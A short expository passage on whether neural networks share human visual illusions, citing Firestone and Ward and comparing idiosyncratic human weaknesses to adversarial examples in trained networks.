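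If seeing alike means making the same errors, one could instead test whether networks share human illusions. Firestone describes the results as mixed, with convolutional networks showing some illusions but not others. He cites Ward, who studied illusions in networks and cautioned that a network may fail to show an illusion because it has not learned which property people are reporting. In Adelson's picture, a system that reports pixel values will call the squares equal, while one that estimates surface colour may make the human error. The two systems could differ because they are doing different tasks, even if each is capable of both.

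Illusions may also give a one-sided picture of human weaknesses. People could discover them without access to anyone's neurons because the same pictures work on nearly everybody, much as some adversarial examples transfer between networks. People would almost never discover a weakness peculiar to one person this way, like the bugs peculiar to one trained network. The lack of recorded cases is therefore poor evidence that human category boundaries are free of such irregularities.
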